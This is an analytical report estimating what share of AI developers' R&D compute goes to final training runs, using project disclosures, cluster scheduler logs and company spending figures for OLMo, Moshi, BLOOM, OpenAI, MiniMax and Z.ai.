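The final runs' share of compute is lower when measured in GPU-hours than in energy. The 2025 study reports 1.65 million GPU-hours in total and 680,000 for development, which leaves 970,000, or 59%, for the final runs. But the final runs' 913 megawatt-hours is too much energy for that many hours. It averages about 780 watts per GPU after allowing for the data center's 20% overhead, and an H100 draws at most 700. The list of final runs includes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another supercomputer, LUMI. The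 GPU-hour total probably omits at least that run, so the 59% is probably too low.

The two-thirds figure is probably too high, because the list of final runs includes six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. These models used about 84 megawatt-hours, and counting them as experiments lowers the final-run share of energy from 67% to 60%.

### Why the share fell for Olmo 3

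For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues put the final-run share of GPU-hours at 17.8%. They attribute the fall in this share mainly to the longer pipeline, since each added stage requires its own experiments. Readers can test this explanation against the paper's figures for each stage.

| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 1,285,000 | 32% |
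| Mid-training, long documents and data mixing | 2.48 million | 62,000 | 2.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 million | 21,000 | 7% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.07 million | 2,000 | 3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 115,000 | 8% |
| **All stages** | **8.34 million** | **1,485,000** | **17.8%** |

Every stage after pre-training had a very low final-run share, as the explanation predicts. But the post-training stages together used only 21% of the compute. Without them, the final-run share would have been 20.5%, still far below the roughly 60% for the earlier models. Pre-training had a final-run share of only 32%. Most of the fall therefore came from more experimentation on the base model.

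Experiments on mid-training and data mixing used 2.4 million GPU-hours, 35% of all development compute, to prepare final runs of 62,000 GPU-hours. Some of these experiments may also have informed the choice of pre-training data, in which case the 32% figure for pre-training is too high.

The totals also make the boundary between a sweep and a final run look clearer than it is here. For one stage of supervised fine-tuning, the institute trained the 32-billion-parameter model twice, with different learning rates, and then merged the two sets of weights. In an ordinary sweep, the team would have discarded one run and counted it as development, but both of these runs contributed to the released model, and Morrison and colleagues count both as final.

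The 17.8% leaves out the synthetic data generation on Frontier, which can be included by comparing energy use. Morrison and colleagues use the same carbon intensity for all three categories, so their emissions estimates are proportional to energy. They estimate emissions of 647 tonnes for final runs, 2,757 for development and 675 for data generation. Final runs therefore account for 19% of the energy if data generation is excluded and 16% if it is included. Generating the data took slightly more energy than all the final runs combined.

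### When only the final run is public

Most developers publish much less than this. For DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1-Zero, DeepSeek reported GPU-hours for the official training only, excluding earlier research and ablations. Khatri and colleagues cite figures for R1-Zero that imply about 2.7 million H800 GPU-hours of pre-training.

A reader cannot calculate the project's total compute from this number alone. The total would be 4 million GPU-hours if the final run took 67% of it, as with the early OLMo models, and about 70 million if the final run took 3.8%, as with Moshi. The disclosure is accurate about what it covers, but it is a poor measure of the compute a company needs to develop such a model.

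In *LLaMA* (2023), the report on its first Llama models, Meta estimated that developing them took 2,048 A100 GPUs about five months and used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity. The estimate includes experiments but doesn't break them down, and it is based on an approximate period instead of a log of runs.

Morrison and colleagues argue that even a single multiplier, the ratio of total development compute to final-run compute, would improve on current practice. Olmo 3's development took 4.6 times as much compute as its final runs, so the whole project, excluding data generation, took 5.6 times as much as the final runs.

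### The accounts side by side

| Project | Denominator | Unit | Final-run share | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, all modules | Nine months of research and training | GPU-hours | 3.8% | Data collection and processing; individual backbone runs |
| Moshi without backbone | As above, minus the backbone | GPU-hours | 1.9% | Data collection and processing; the backbone |
| Moshi's backbone | All backbone training | GPU-hours | 15.5% | Any breakdown of its experiments |
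| BLOOM | The workshop's jobs on Jean Zay | GPU-hours, two chip types | 31% | Compute elsewhere; counts released small models as experiments |
| BLOOM | As above | Energy, from rated power | 37% | As above |
| OPT | Developers' rough statement | Carbon emissions | About 50% | Any breakdown |
| Earlier OLMo models | Development and final runs | Energy | 67%, or 60% for released models only | A breakdown of post-training; power use outside the GPUs |
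| Earlier OLMo models | Development and final runs | GPU-hours | 59% | Probably the final run on LUMI |
| Olmo 3 | Development and final runs | GPU-hours | 17.8% | Data generation |
| Olmo 3 | As above, plus data generation | Energy | 16% | Earlier generations' research |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None published | GPU-hours | Unknown | Earlier research and ablations |

The choice of unit changes a project's figure by several percentage points, but it cannot explain a range from 4% to 67%. These figures are all project totals, unlike the cluster and company totals in later sections.

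### Testing the explanations

López-Rauhut and colleagues offer several reasons for Moshi's low share: the model was new, Kyutai was new, and its logs included work that other accounts omit. The second reason is closely related to the fact that established teams reuse earlier research.

More complete logging is the weakest explanation for Moshi's low final-run share. If Kyutai had not recorded its failed runs and debugging, the share would have been 4.4%. Leaving out the ablations and safety analyses as well would have raised it to 5.1%. If the log had also missed the whole experimentation stage, which used a quarter of the project's compute, the share would have been about 8% at most, half that of Kyutai's own backbone and less than half that of Olmo 3. Incomplete records may still inflate the shares of other projects, particularly BLOOM.

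The evidence that novelty matters is much stronger because it comes from comparisons within one team. Kyutai's main model needed about six times as much compute per unit of final training as its backbone did, and the data generator took far less compute to develop once the main model existed. But a familiar type of model can also have a low share. Olmo 3 is a conventional text model, and its 17.8% is close to the 15.5% for Kyutai's backbone.

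The length of the final run also affects its share of compute, although López-Rauhut and colleagues don't give this as a reason. Moshi's experiments took about 3.1 million GPU-hours and BLOOM's about 2.4 million, mostly on older chips. The final runs differed far more, taking about 120,000 GPU-hours for Moshi and 1.08 million for BLOOM. If Moshi's final runs had been as long as BLOOM's, with the same experiments, their share would have been 26%. In practice, full-size experiments would also have taken more compute, and Kyutai would probably have run fewer of them. The length of the final run would also help explain why the tokenizer had a tiny share even though it was not especially new.

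The effect of Kyutai's inexperience as an organisation is harder to isolate. Its backbone is the best test, since other teams have built similar models. The fairest comparison is with the Olmo 3 base model, which had a share of 20.5% before any post-training, or 32% for pre-training alone. Kyutai therefore needed between 1.3 and 2 times as much compute per unit of final training as the established laboratory behind Olmo 3, and differences in ambition and model size could account for some of that. BigScience was also a new collaboration, and BLOOM's share was 31%. Inexperience may have contributed to Moshi's low share, but it cannot explain most of the gap.

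Moshi's data generator shows that reusing earlier work can save a great deal of compute. Across the Olmo generations, however, the final run's share fell from about 60% to 18%, even though the institute had more of its own research to build on each time. The savings from reuse evidently did not keep up with the compute used for new experiments. Project totals also leave out earlier work that was reused. Olmo 3's total excludes the experiments for earlier Olmo models, and BLOOM's excludes the published research that its designers relied on. Including that work would raise the total but not the final run's compute, so each share in the table is an upper limit on the final run's share of all the compute that made the model possible.

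## What the job records of shared clusters show

Few developers have added up every run behind a model, but every large cluster logs its jobs. Researchers have used these scheduler logs to estimate how clusters divide their time among kinds of work. On two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, pretraining took 69.5% and 94.0% of GPU time. In the project totals, final runs took much smaller shares, with 18% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3 and under 4% for Moshi. Most of this difference comes from which jobs the Shanghai researchers labelled "pretraining".

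### From a log to a breakdown

The method has three steps. The researcher multiplies each job's GPUs by its duration, assigns each job to a type, and adds up the GPU-hours in each type:

share of a type = (sum of GPUs × hours over jobs of that type) / (sum of GPUs × hours over all jobs)

The second step is the difficult one because a scheduler log has no field for a job's purpose. Researchers have to infer the purpose from the job's name, size and exit state, and from the team that submitted it.

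Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Horizontally Fused Training Array*, describe their rules in unusual detail. They studied 51,338 jobs that ran between July and September 2020 at the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. They were looking for training jobs that researchers launch again and again with small changes, as in a hyperparameter sweep. A job had to pass three tests:

- It requested a single GPU and did not ask for a particular server, so it could not be part of a larger job.
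- The same user submitted a batch of such jobs within 60 seconds, which suggests that a script launched them.
- The names in the batch were nearly identical, scoring at least 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical.

The score depends on how many single-character edits turn one job name into the other. On the usual scale, "resnet-adam-lr0.001" and "resnet-adam-lr0.002" score 0.95 because they differ by one character in 19, so they pass. Changing "adam" to "sgd" takes four edits and lowers the score to 0.79, so a sweep over optimizers with job names this short would fail the test.

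By these rules, repetitive single-GPU training used 46.2% of the 472,000 GPU-hours in the log, training on several GPUs used 24.0%, and isolated single-GPU jobs used 3.5%. The remaining 26.3% went to other work and to jobs the team could not identify. Wang and colleagues also found that the job names within a batch often differed only in a learning rate or an optimizer setting. They interviewed 11 of the cluster's most active users, and seven said that more than half of their jobs were repetitive single-GPU training.

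The 46.2% is the closest measure of the sweep share in these logs, but it is only approximate. It includes repeats of one model with different random seeds, which test whether a result is stable, and leaves out sweeps that need several GPUs per run or that a researcher launches by hand over an afternoon. The users were about 500 academics working on many separate papers, so the figure is weak evidence about a company preparing one large model.

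### Where classification fails

Missing labels are the most obvious problem. The operator of a shared platform may be unable to see what its customers are running. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a platform whose operators could not use tenants' job configurations for privacy reasons, so they recognised training jobs from the pattern of network traffic between machines. This pattern shows which GPUs are training a model together, but not whether the run is a trial.

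A team's name can also be too vague to show what type of job it ran. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) sorts ten days of jobs on a university cluster by the user's department. Chemistry and chemical and biological engineering together reserved 61% of the GPU time, and computer science reserved 4.9%. The department labels do not distinguish a chemist training a neural network from one simulating molecules.

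*One job can hold many experiments.* Wang and colleagues built a tool that merges the models in a sweep into one job and trains them together on one GPU, which cut the GPU-hours for tuning by a factor of up to 5.1. The merged sweep would look like an isolated training job in the scheduler log. Conversely, engineers in Shanghai originally split the evaluation of each checkpoint into separate jobs, one for each of about 60 datasets.

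Restarts split one training run into several job records. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 11 months of jobs on two Meta clusters, where no job could last longer than seven days. A run as long as BLOOM's, which took 118 days, would have needed at least 17 jobs there. Hardware failures also interrupted jobs on 1,024 GPUs every 7.9 hours on average, which implies about 90 interruptions in a month of training.

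Meta's scheduler restarted a job under the same ID if a failed hardware check had stopped it, but jobs continued for other reasons could have new IDs, so Kokolis and colleagues grouped related jobs into "job runs" for part of their analysis. Without this grouping, the cluster's total GPU-hours would still be right, but anyone looking for the final run might find only its last piece. The total also includes training that jobs repeated when they crashed and had to resume from their last checkpoint.

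Job records count reserved GPUs in full even when they are idle. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, took readings every second from 756 GPUs on an academic cluster. In jobs of two hours or more, the GPUs were active for 61% of their allocated time. They had no program loaded for another 24%, for instance because the job was still downloading a model, and a loaded program did almost nothing for the remaining 15%.

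Idle time affects some types of job more than others. In *SAKURAONE*, the median utilisation was 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 servers and 23.4% for jobs on one server. Small jobs therefore have a smaller share of the FLOP than of the GPU-hours. The same is probably true of the repetitive jobs at the Vector Institute, since none in a sample of 13 kept the GPU's processing cores active for more than 24% of the time.

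A short log may cover an unusual period in a cluster's use. *BootSeer* (2025) covers one week on a large organisation's cluster, so a final pre-training run could take up the whole log or fall outside it. The Vector log spans two months, but it covers the largest group of GPUs, 480 of the institute's least powerful, for the whole period and the other 480 for only the last 11 days. Even running without a break, those other 480 GPUs could have supplied at most 127,000 GPU-hours. At least 73% of the recorded time therefore came from the least powerful chips, which are a natural place for small single-GPU jobs.

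### The two clusters in Shanghai

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* still provides the most useful published log, because it sorts jobs by purpose and covers six months, from March to August 2023. The laboratory was then developing language models with 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters on two clusters, Seren and Kalos, in the Acme data center.

| | Seren | Kalos |
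|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 GPUs | 2,288 | 2,416 |
| GPU jobs in the log | 664,000 | 20,000 |
| Average GPUs per job | 5.7 | 26.8 |
| Pretraining, share of jobs | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Pretraining, share of GPU time | 69.5% | 94.0% |

Evaluation was the most common type of job on both clusters. On Kalos it made up 92.9% of the jobs but used 0.8% of the GPU time. An evaluation job typically used fewer than 4 GPUs for a short time, while pretraining jobs often used more than 100.

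The difference between 69.5% and 94.0% comes largely from how the laboratory assigned work. It reserved most of its capacity for pretraining and ran evaluation at low priority on what was left. It ran supervised fine-tuning and work on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, only on Seren. Kalos was therefore closer to a dedicated pretraining machine, so its high pretraining share is weak evidence of how the laboratory divided its compute overall. If the two clusters were equally busy, pretraining took about 82% of their combined GPU time.

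The logs are also from 2023. The study's only post-training category is supervised fine-tuning, so it has none for reinforcement learning, which took 17% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3. A laboratory that sorted its jobs the same way today would probably find that pretraining took a smaller share.

### What "pretraining" covered

The Shanghai labels came from each job's division and name, neither of which depends on what happened to the weights afterwards. So an abandoned full-size run, a smaller run to compare datasets and the run that produced a released model could all have the same label.

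The pretraining label is broad enough to include work repeated after interruptions. The percentages above imply that Kalos had about 640 pretraining jobs in six months, some of which were restarts. The study charts the progress of two large models, with 104 billion and 123 billion parameters, which engineers restarted by hand after each interruption, sometimes at night. The 104-billion-parameter model was an early attempt on unfinished software, and it lost a substantial part of its progress when restarts went back to old checkpoints.

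The GPU time spent on pretraining could also have included many trial runs. Kalos could supply at most 10.7 million GPU-hours over the six months, so pretraining's 94% share was at most about 10 million. BLOOM's final run took 1.08 million GPU-hours on the same type of chip, so Kalos's pretraining time could have covered up to nine runs of that size.

*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) draws on a later log with even more pretraining jobs. The 3,079 it examines, from the first five months of 2024, account for only about half of the GPU-hours of all language-model training jobs on the cluster. No developer releases thousands of language models in five months, so most of these jobs must have been trials, restarts or parts of longer runs.

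The Shanghai pretraining category is too narrow in that it leaves out the pretraining of multimodal models, which the researchers counted with other multimodal work. These models were smaller and exploratory. Including them would raise Seren's 69.5%, but would not bring it any closer to the share used for final runs.

### Job size and exit state as substitutes

When a log lacks usable labels, researchers often report the size of jobs instead. *SAKURAONE* reports job sizes for a cluster of 800 H100 GPUs in Japan that a single medical language-model project used between December 2024 and March 2025. Jobs on 17 or more servers (at least 136 GPUs) made up 3.3% of jobs and used 73.3% of the GPU time, while single-server jobs made up 76.9% of jobs and used 1.8% of the GPU time.

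Other clusters have equally lopsided job counts, but large jobs' share of GPU time varies widely.

| Cluster | Main use | Jobs counted as large | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos | Language-model pretraining | 256 or more GPUs | Over 96% |
| SAKURAONE | One language-model project | 136 or more GPUs | 73.3% |
| Meta RSC-1 | General AI research | 256 or more GPUs | Over 66% |
| Meta RSC-2 | Computer vision research | 256 or more GPUs | Over 52% |
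| Vector Institute | Academic research | 2 or more GPUs | 24.0% |

The order follows what each cluster was for. Meta's logs are by far the largest of these, covering 4 million jobs and over 150 million GPU-hours. Kokolis and colleagues found that the jobs were more varied than those on a cluster that only trains language models. Over 40% of the training jobs used a single GPU, for development or model evaluation.

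A job's size doesn't reliably show its purpose, because experiments can be large too. On Kalos, jobs on 256 or more GPUs took over 96% of the GPU time, slightly more than all pretraining jobs combined, so at least some large jobs had another purpose. Debugging jobs there came in a wide range of sizes. In the Japanese project, the large jobs were mostly *continued pretraining*, which trains an existing model further on new text. The team tried various datasets and started from two base models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, so the 73.3% includes comparisons between alternatives. It excludes the original pretraining of both base models, which other companies had done on their own machines.

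The project's log also shows how much the mix of job sizes can depend on the months chosen. The team kept submitting jobs on 17 to 32 servers from mid-January to early March. From mid-February, jobs on 3 to 16 servers became more frequent, probably because the team had begun fine-tuning. Judged by January alone, the project would have appeared to consist almost entirely of large runs.

Exit states are even easier to misread. Jobs that users cancelled took 73.5% of the project's GPU time, but not all of that time was wasted. The team often could not tell in advance how many training steps a run would need, so they set a high maximum, watched the loss and stopped the job when the model had stopped improving, which was a success, or when the run had become unproductive. The log records both outcomes as "cancelled". The "failed" state accounted for 16.9% of jobs but only 0.3% of the GPU time,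 because most failed jobs crashed early.

In the Shanghai study, cancelled jobs likewise took over 60% of GPU time, although they were about 7% of all jobs. According to the researchers, users also cancelled jobs to pause a run and adjust its settings after a sudden rise in the loss, or to stop a run that had frozen without an error message. Jobs that ended as "completed" used 20% to 30% of the GPU time. An analyst who looked for the final runs among the completed jobs would miss most of the compute, and possibly the final runs themselves.

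### Newer logs

Logs from 2025 and 2026 have provided more new information about failures and idle time than about the purposes of jobs. Lei and colleagues used keyword searches to sort their jobs into training, batch inference, serving and other work, and they intended these labels only as rough groups. Their training group does not separate sweeps from final runs.

*Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a richer source, a log of 500 language-model training jobs from a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, with the code and output of each job. The code could show that a job was an ablation when its name did not. But the researchers collected this log to improve scheduling, and they used public logs, such as those from Acme, for their other tests.

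Detailed logs remain scarce partly because of confidentiality. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes pre-training on 504 GPUs under a South Korean government program. Its data include records of automatic restarts, which would help an analyst reconstruct a long run, but contracts prevent the researchers from releasing them.

### Pretraining jobs and final runs

Reclassifying a complete project log in the Shanghai manner removes most of the apparent conflict. For Olmo 3, a broad "pretraining" label would cover pre-training, mid-training, long-document training and data mixing. These stages took 6.55 million of the project's 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 79%, which falls between the figures for Seren and Kalos. The final runs in the same stages took 1.35 million, or 16%. The 79% and the 16% describe the same project, and both are correct. (For Moshi, the corresponding figures are about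 49% and 3.5%.)

Some developers report compute only for the runs that led to the released model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for this sequence of runs, excluding tests, discarded runs, retries, ablations and experimental branches. A scheduler log would also contain the excluded jobs, many with names similar to those of the listed runs.

An invented log shows how much the choice of rule can change the result. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs runs the following jobs in one month, using 500,000 GPU-hours in total.

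| Name in the log | Jobs | GPUs × hours, each | GPU-hours | Exit state | What the jobs were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pt-30b-a | 1 | 800 × 125 | 100,000 | Cancelled | A full-size run that the team abandoned |
| pt-3b-mix | 25 | 80 × 75 | 150,000 | Completed | Ablations of the training data |
| pt-30b-b | 1 | 800 × 100 | 80,000 | Failed | Final pre-training, until a server broke |
| pt-30b-b | 1 | 800 × 150 | 120,000 | Cancelled | Final pre-training, until the loss levelled off |
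| sft-30b | 10 | 80 × 25 | 20,000 | Completed | Fine-tuning runs, one of which the team released |
| eval | 2,000 | 2 × 2.5 | 10,000 | Completed | Evaluation |
| run7 | 1 | 80 × 250 | 20,000 | Completed | A sweep of small models inside one job |

The final training run consists of both jobs named pt-30b-b and one of the ten fine-tuning jobs. Together they used 202,000 GPU-hours, so the final-run share is 40%. An analyst with only the log could get very different numbers.

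| What the analyst counts as the final run | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Every job with a name beginning "pt" | 90% |
| Every job on 256 or more GPUs | 60% |
| The jobs that produced the released weights | 40% |
| The same, but missing the job before the restart | 24% |
| The same, but only jobs that ended as "completed" | 0.4% |

The first row follows the Shanghai method most closely, and the share it gives is more than twice the true share. Most of the excess comes from the 25 data ablations, none of which is especially large.

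The final-run share also depends on the period the log covers. Suppose the ablations and the abandoned run took place in the first half of the month and everything else in the second. A log of only the second half would contain 250,000 GPU-hours, and the correct final-run share would be 81%. The share can also change after the log ends. If the team decides a month later to release the weights of pt-30b-a after all, its 100,000 GPU-hours become final training and the share for the whole month rises from 40% to 60%.

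The final pretraining runs of the laboratory's language models therefore took at most 94.0% of the Kalos cluster's GPU time, and they may have taken far less. To narrow the range, the laboratory would have to say which of the roughly 640 pretraining jobs led to weights that it released.

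## Estimates from company accounts

A company's accounts give its total spending but don't list individual jobs. An outsider can still estimate the share spent on final training runs, without having to sort jobs by purpose, which the Shanghai researchers did. The method is to estimate the cost of the final runs from public information about the released models, then divide by the total. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, did this for three companies. They estimated that final training runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

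### From spending to a share

The method starts with the denominator, the amount a company spent on R&D compute over about a year. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to disclose this spending when they listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026.

Denain and Wu then match that spending to the models it paid for, allowing one quarter between spending and release. They match MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released between October 2024 and September 2025.

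They then estimate the FLOP of each model's pre-training and post-training, mostly from Epoch's own database. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they count the base only once. This formula turns the FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

An H800 has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 25% utilisation it delivers about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP per hour. Training a model that needs 10^24 FLOP would therefore take about 1.1 million GPU-hours and, at $2 per GPU-hour, cost about $2.2 million. The formula also converts spending into compute. At the same utilisation and price, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours, or about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

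Neither the utilisation nor the price is public. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The run in the example would cost $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $5.6 million at 15% utilisation and $3.00 an hour.

To measure how this uncertainty affects the final share, they repeat the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the assumed ranges (Monte Carlo simulation). Each repetition uses the same utilisation and price for all of a company's models, because both depend largely on the market and the period. Errors in these two inputs therefore shift every model's estimated cost in the same direction and do not average out.

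The last step is to divide the models' total cost by the reported spending. That total is an estimate for all three companies, including the two whose spending figures come from listing documents.

### The results

| Company and spending period | R&D compute spending | Implied cost of final runs | Final-run share | Source of the spending figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | Press reports |
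| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | Listing documents |
| MiniMax without its video models | $141 million | $17 million | 12.2% | Listing documents |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | Listing documents |

These shares are central estimates with wide ranges. For MiniMax without its video models, the 90% range is 6.4% to 23.5%, which includes the central estimates for all three companies.

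OpenAI's denominator is the least certain. Epoch AI took it from reports in The Information and The New York Times, which drew on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. The documents, which included projections for the last quarter of the year, gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for "amortized" research compute, meaning one year's portion of a cost spread over several years.

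Epoch assumed a two-year spread, which doubles the research figure from $1 billion to $2 billion and makes the R&D total $5 billion. If the $1 billion was the whole year's research cost, the total falls to $4 billion and the final run's share rises to 12%. A four-year spread would make the total $7 billion and the share about 7%.

The cost estimate for OpenAI's final training runs depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated that model's cost from the cluster's size and the run's length, for which it had better evidence than for the FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, running for 90 to 165 days. Values near the middle of each range give about $390 million, roughly four fifths of the total for OpenAI's final runs. GPT-4.5 would have cost $130 million, or 3% of the $5 billion, with every input at its low end, and $1.2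 billion, or 24%, with every input at its high end, though both extremes are unlikely.

MiniMax's share also depends on a single model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not disclose enough to determine the model's training compute precisely, so Denain and Wu estimate its cost at $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. If the other models cost $17 million, MiniMax's final-run share would be 16% at the low end of that range and 48% at the high end.

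Leaving out the video models gives a share of 12.2%. This is a lower bound because it removes their final runs from the numerator but keeps their experiments in the denominator. Hailuo, MiniMax's video product, brought in 32.7% of the company's revenue in 2025. If it also used 32.7% of the R&D compute, the share for the remaining models would be about 18%.

The length of the spending period is also somewhat uncertain. Another Epoch AI analysis cites the same prospectus for $142 million of R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, almost the same amount that Denain and Wu give for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right, their denominator omits a quarter's spending. If that quarter's spending were $30 million, including it would lower the share from 22.6% to 18.6%.

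Z.ai's figure covers only fees paid to outside computing services. The company also owns and leases some equipment, and its prospectus does not separate the part used for R&D. Including that part would raise the total and lower the final run's share of it.

Timing could shift Z.ai's share the other way. The second Epoch analysis puts Z.ai's R&D compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves $33 million of the $216 million for the previous half-year. Because spending rose so fast, the one-quarter shift makes a large difference. If half of the $183 million went towards models that Z.ai released after September 2025, spending on the earlier models would be about $125 million, and their final runs would account for 21% of it.

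Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The middle of the appendix's range is about a third of the middle of the main text's, so the same reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much. For a model whose reinforcement learning took 5% as many FLOP as its pre-training, using the appendix's range would raise the cost of the whole final run by about 22%, and would raise a share of 12% to nearly 15%. The effect is larger for models with more reinforcement learning.

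### From dollars back to FLOP

All of these estimates are shares of spending, while legal thresholds are set in FLOP. Experiments probably run at lower utilisation than final runs, but Denain and Wu do not calculate how much this would change the shares.

Suppose all GPU-hours cost $2, and OpenAI's final runs achieved 25% utilisation while everything else achieved 12.5%. The $480 million spent on final runs would have bought 240 million GPU-hours, or about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP at H100 speed. The other $4.52 billion would have bought 2.26 billion GPU-hours, or about 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP. Final runs would then account for 17.5% of FLOP, nearly twice their share of spending.

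The general formula is

share of FLOP = s / (s + k · (1 − s))

where s is the final runs' share of spending and k is the utilisation of the other work relative to that of the final runs.

| Estimate | Share of spending | Share of FLOP, k = 1/2 | Share of FLOP, k = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 18% | 30% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 37% | 54% |
| MiniMax without video models | 12.2% | 22% | 36% |
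| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22% | 36% |

A k of one quarter is conceivable. On the Japanese cluster in the previous section, the median utilisation of single-server jobs was about a quarter of that of jobs on 17 to 32 servers, although the monitoring software used a looser measure than the fraction of peak arithmetic. But many R&D jobs are large, and large experiments can keep their chips as busy as a final run does. For OpenAI's final runs to make up half of its FLOP, the rest of its R&D would have had to run at about a ninth of the final runs' utilisation.

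Price differences would have a similar effect. If a company runs its experiments on older chips that rent for less, each dollar buys more GPU-hours, but each GPU-hour delivers fewer FLOP. Company accounts do not contain the information needed to correct for this.

### What is in the remainder

Subtracting the final runs leaves 77% to 90% of R&D compute spending. The accounts do not divide this remainder among sweeps, ablations, data generation, basic research and unreleased models, and a single abandoned model could make up a large part of it. The method therefore cannot distinguish a company that ran thousands of small sweeps from one that trained two full-size models and released one.

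The remainder also includes models that a company sells without announcing them, because Denain and Wu count only public releases. They expect the effect to be small, because companies probably build such models with a little extra training on a base model they have also released.

OpenAI's reported split between "training" and "research" does not supply this missing detail. Epoch combined the two categories because it did not know where OpenAI draws the line between them. The estimated cost of the final runs is only 16% of the $3 billion labelled as training, so that label almost certainly covers a great deal of experimentation. The "pretraining" category in the Shanghai logs has the same weakness.

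The shares estimated from company accounts are close to the 17.8% of GPU-hours for Olmo 3, but the similarity only weakly supports either figure because a company's total covers more than one project.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu use their results to test the prediction that companies behind the frontier spend a larger fraction of their R&D compute on final runs than companies at the frontier. A company at the frontier faces many plausible research directions and has to spend compute to find out which ones work. A company further behind can learn this from published papers, rumours or a leading model's behaviour, and even knowing that something is possible saves effort. It can also train on a leading model's outputs, which is called distillation.

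MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, and there is evidence that the company borrowed from frontier developers. Anthropic accused it of distilling Claude using over 13 million exchanges. Z.ai's 12.3% is much closer to OpenAI's 9.6%, and the evidence that Z.ai used distillation is weaker. Andon Labs found that GLM-5, a later Z.ai model, often identified itself as Claude, but a model could learn to do that from AI-written text on the web.

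Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The uncertainties above make it an even weaker test, because they are as large as the differences between the companies. Either excluding MiniMax's video models or changing the assumption about timing for Z.ai makes the two companies' shares similar.

The comparison also mixes years. OpenAI's figure is for 2024 spending, which included the unusually large GPT-4.5 run, while most of the two Chinese companies' spending was in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI's next flagship had a smaller final run because new post-training methods gave better results than more pre-training would have. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If its final runs had cost $480 million again in 2025, their share would have fallen to about 5%. Both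 Chinese companies fit the prediction better when compared with that share.

A low share does not show that a follower had to rediscover everything, either, because the share depends on the size of the final runs as well as on the experiments. Z.ai spent about $190 million on everything other than final runs, while OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion, or 24 times as much. OpenAI's final runs cost about 18 times as much as Z.ai's. Z.ai therefore had a far smaller budget for experiments, but it also trained far smaller models, and the two differences nearly cancel when the share is calculated. A better test would compare how much two companies spent on experiments to reach the same level of performance, and how much later the follower reached it. The company figures do not yet show whether savings like those on Kyutai's data generator also pass from one company to another.

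### R&D and serving users in 2025 and 2026

Newer figures say more about the division between R&D and serving users than about the division within R&D. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that R&D and serving each took about half of the company's compute in 2025, whereas R&D took more in 2024. Press reports put its cloud compute spending for 2025 at $16 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so each half was about $8 billion. That is slightly below the earlier projection of $9 billion for R&D. (OpenAI's spending of all kinds that year came to $34 billion, in a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.)

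| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share of the two | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion, including internal use | At most $3.0 billion | At least 66% | Listing documents and an estimate |
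| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Listing documents |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Listing documents |

The OpenAI and Anthropic rows are not fully comparable because they treat sales through cloud companies differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute cloud companies use to sell access to its models, while OpenAI did not before 2026. Epoch roughly estimates that adding the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models would raise OpenAI's 2025 total by around 25%. R&D's share of the total would then fall from half to 40%.

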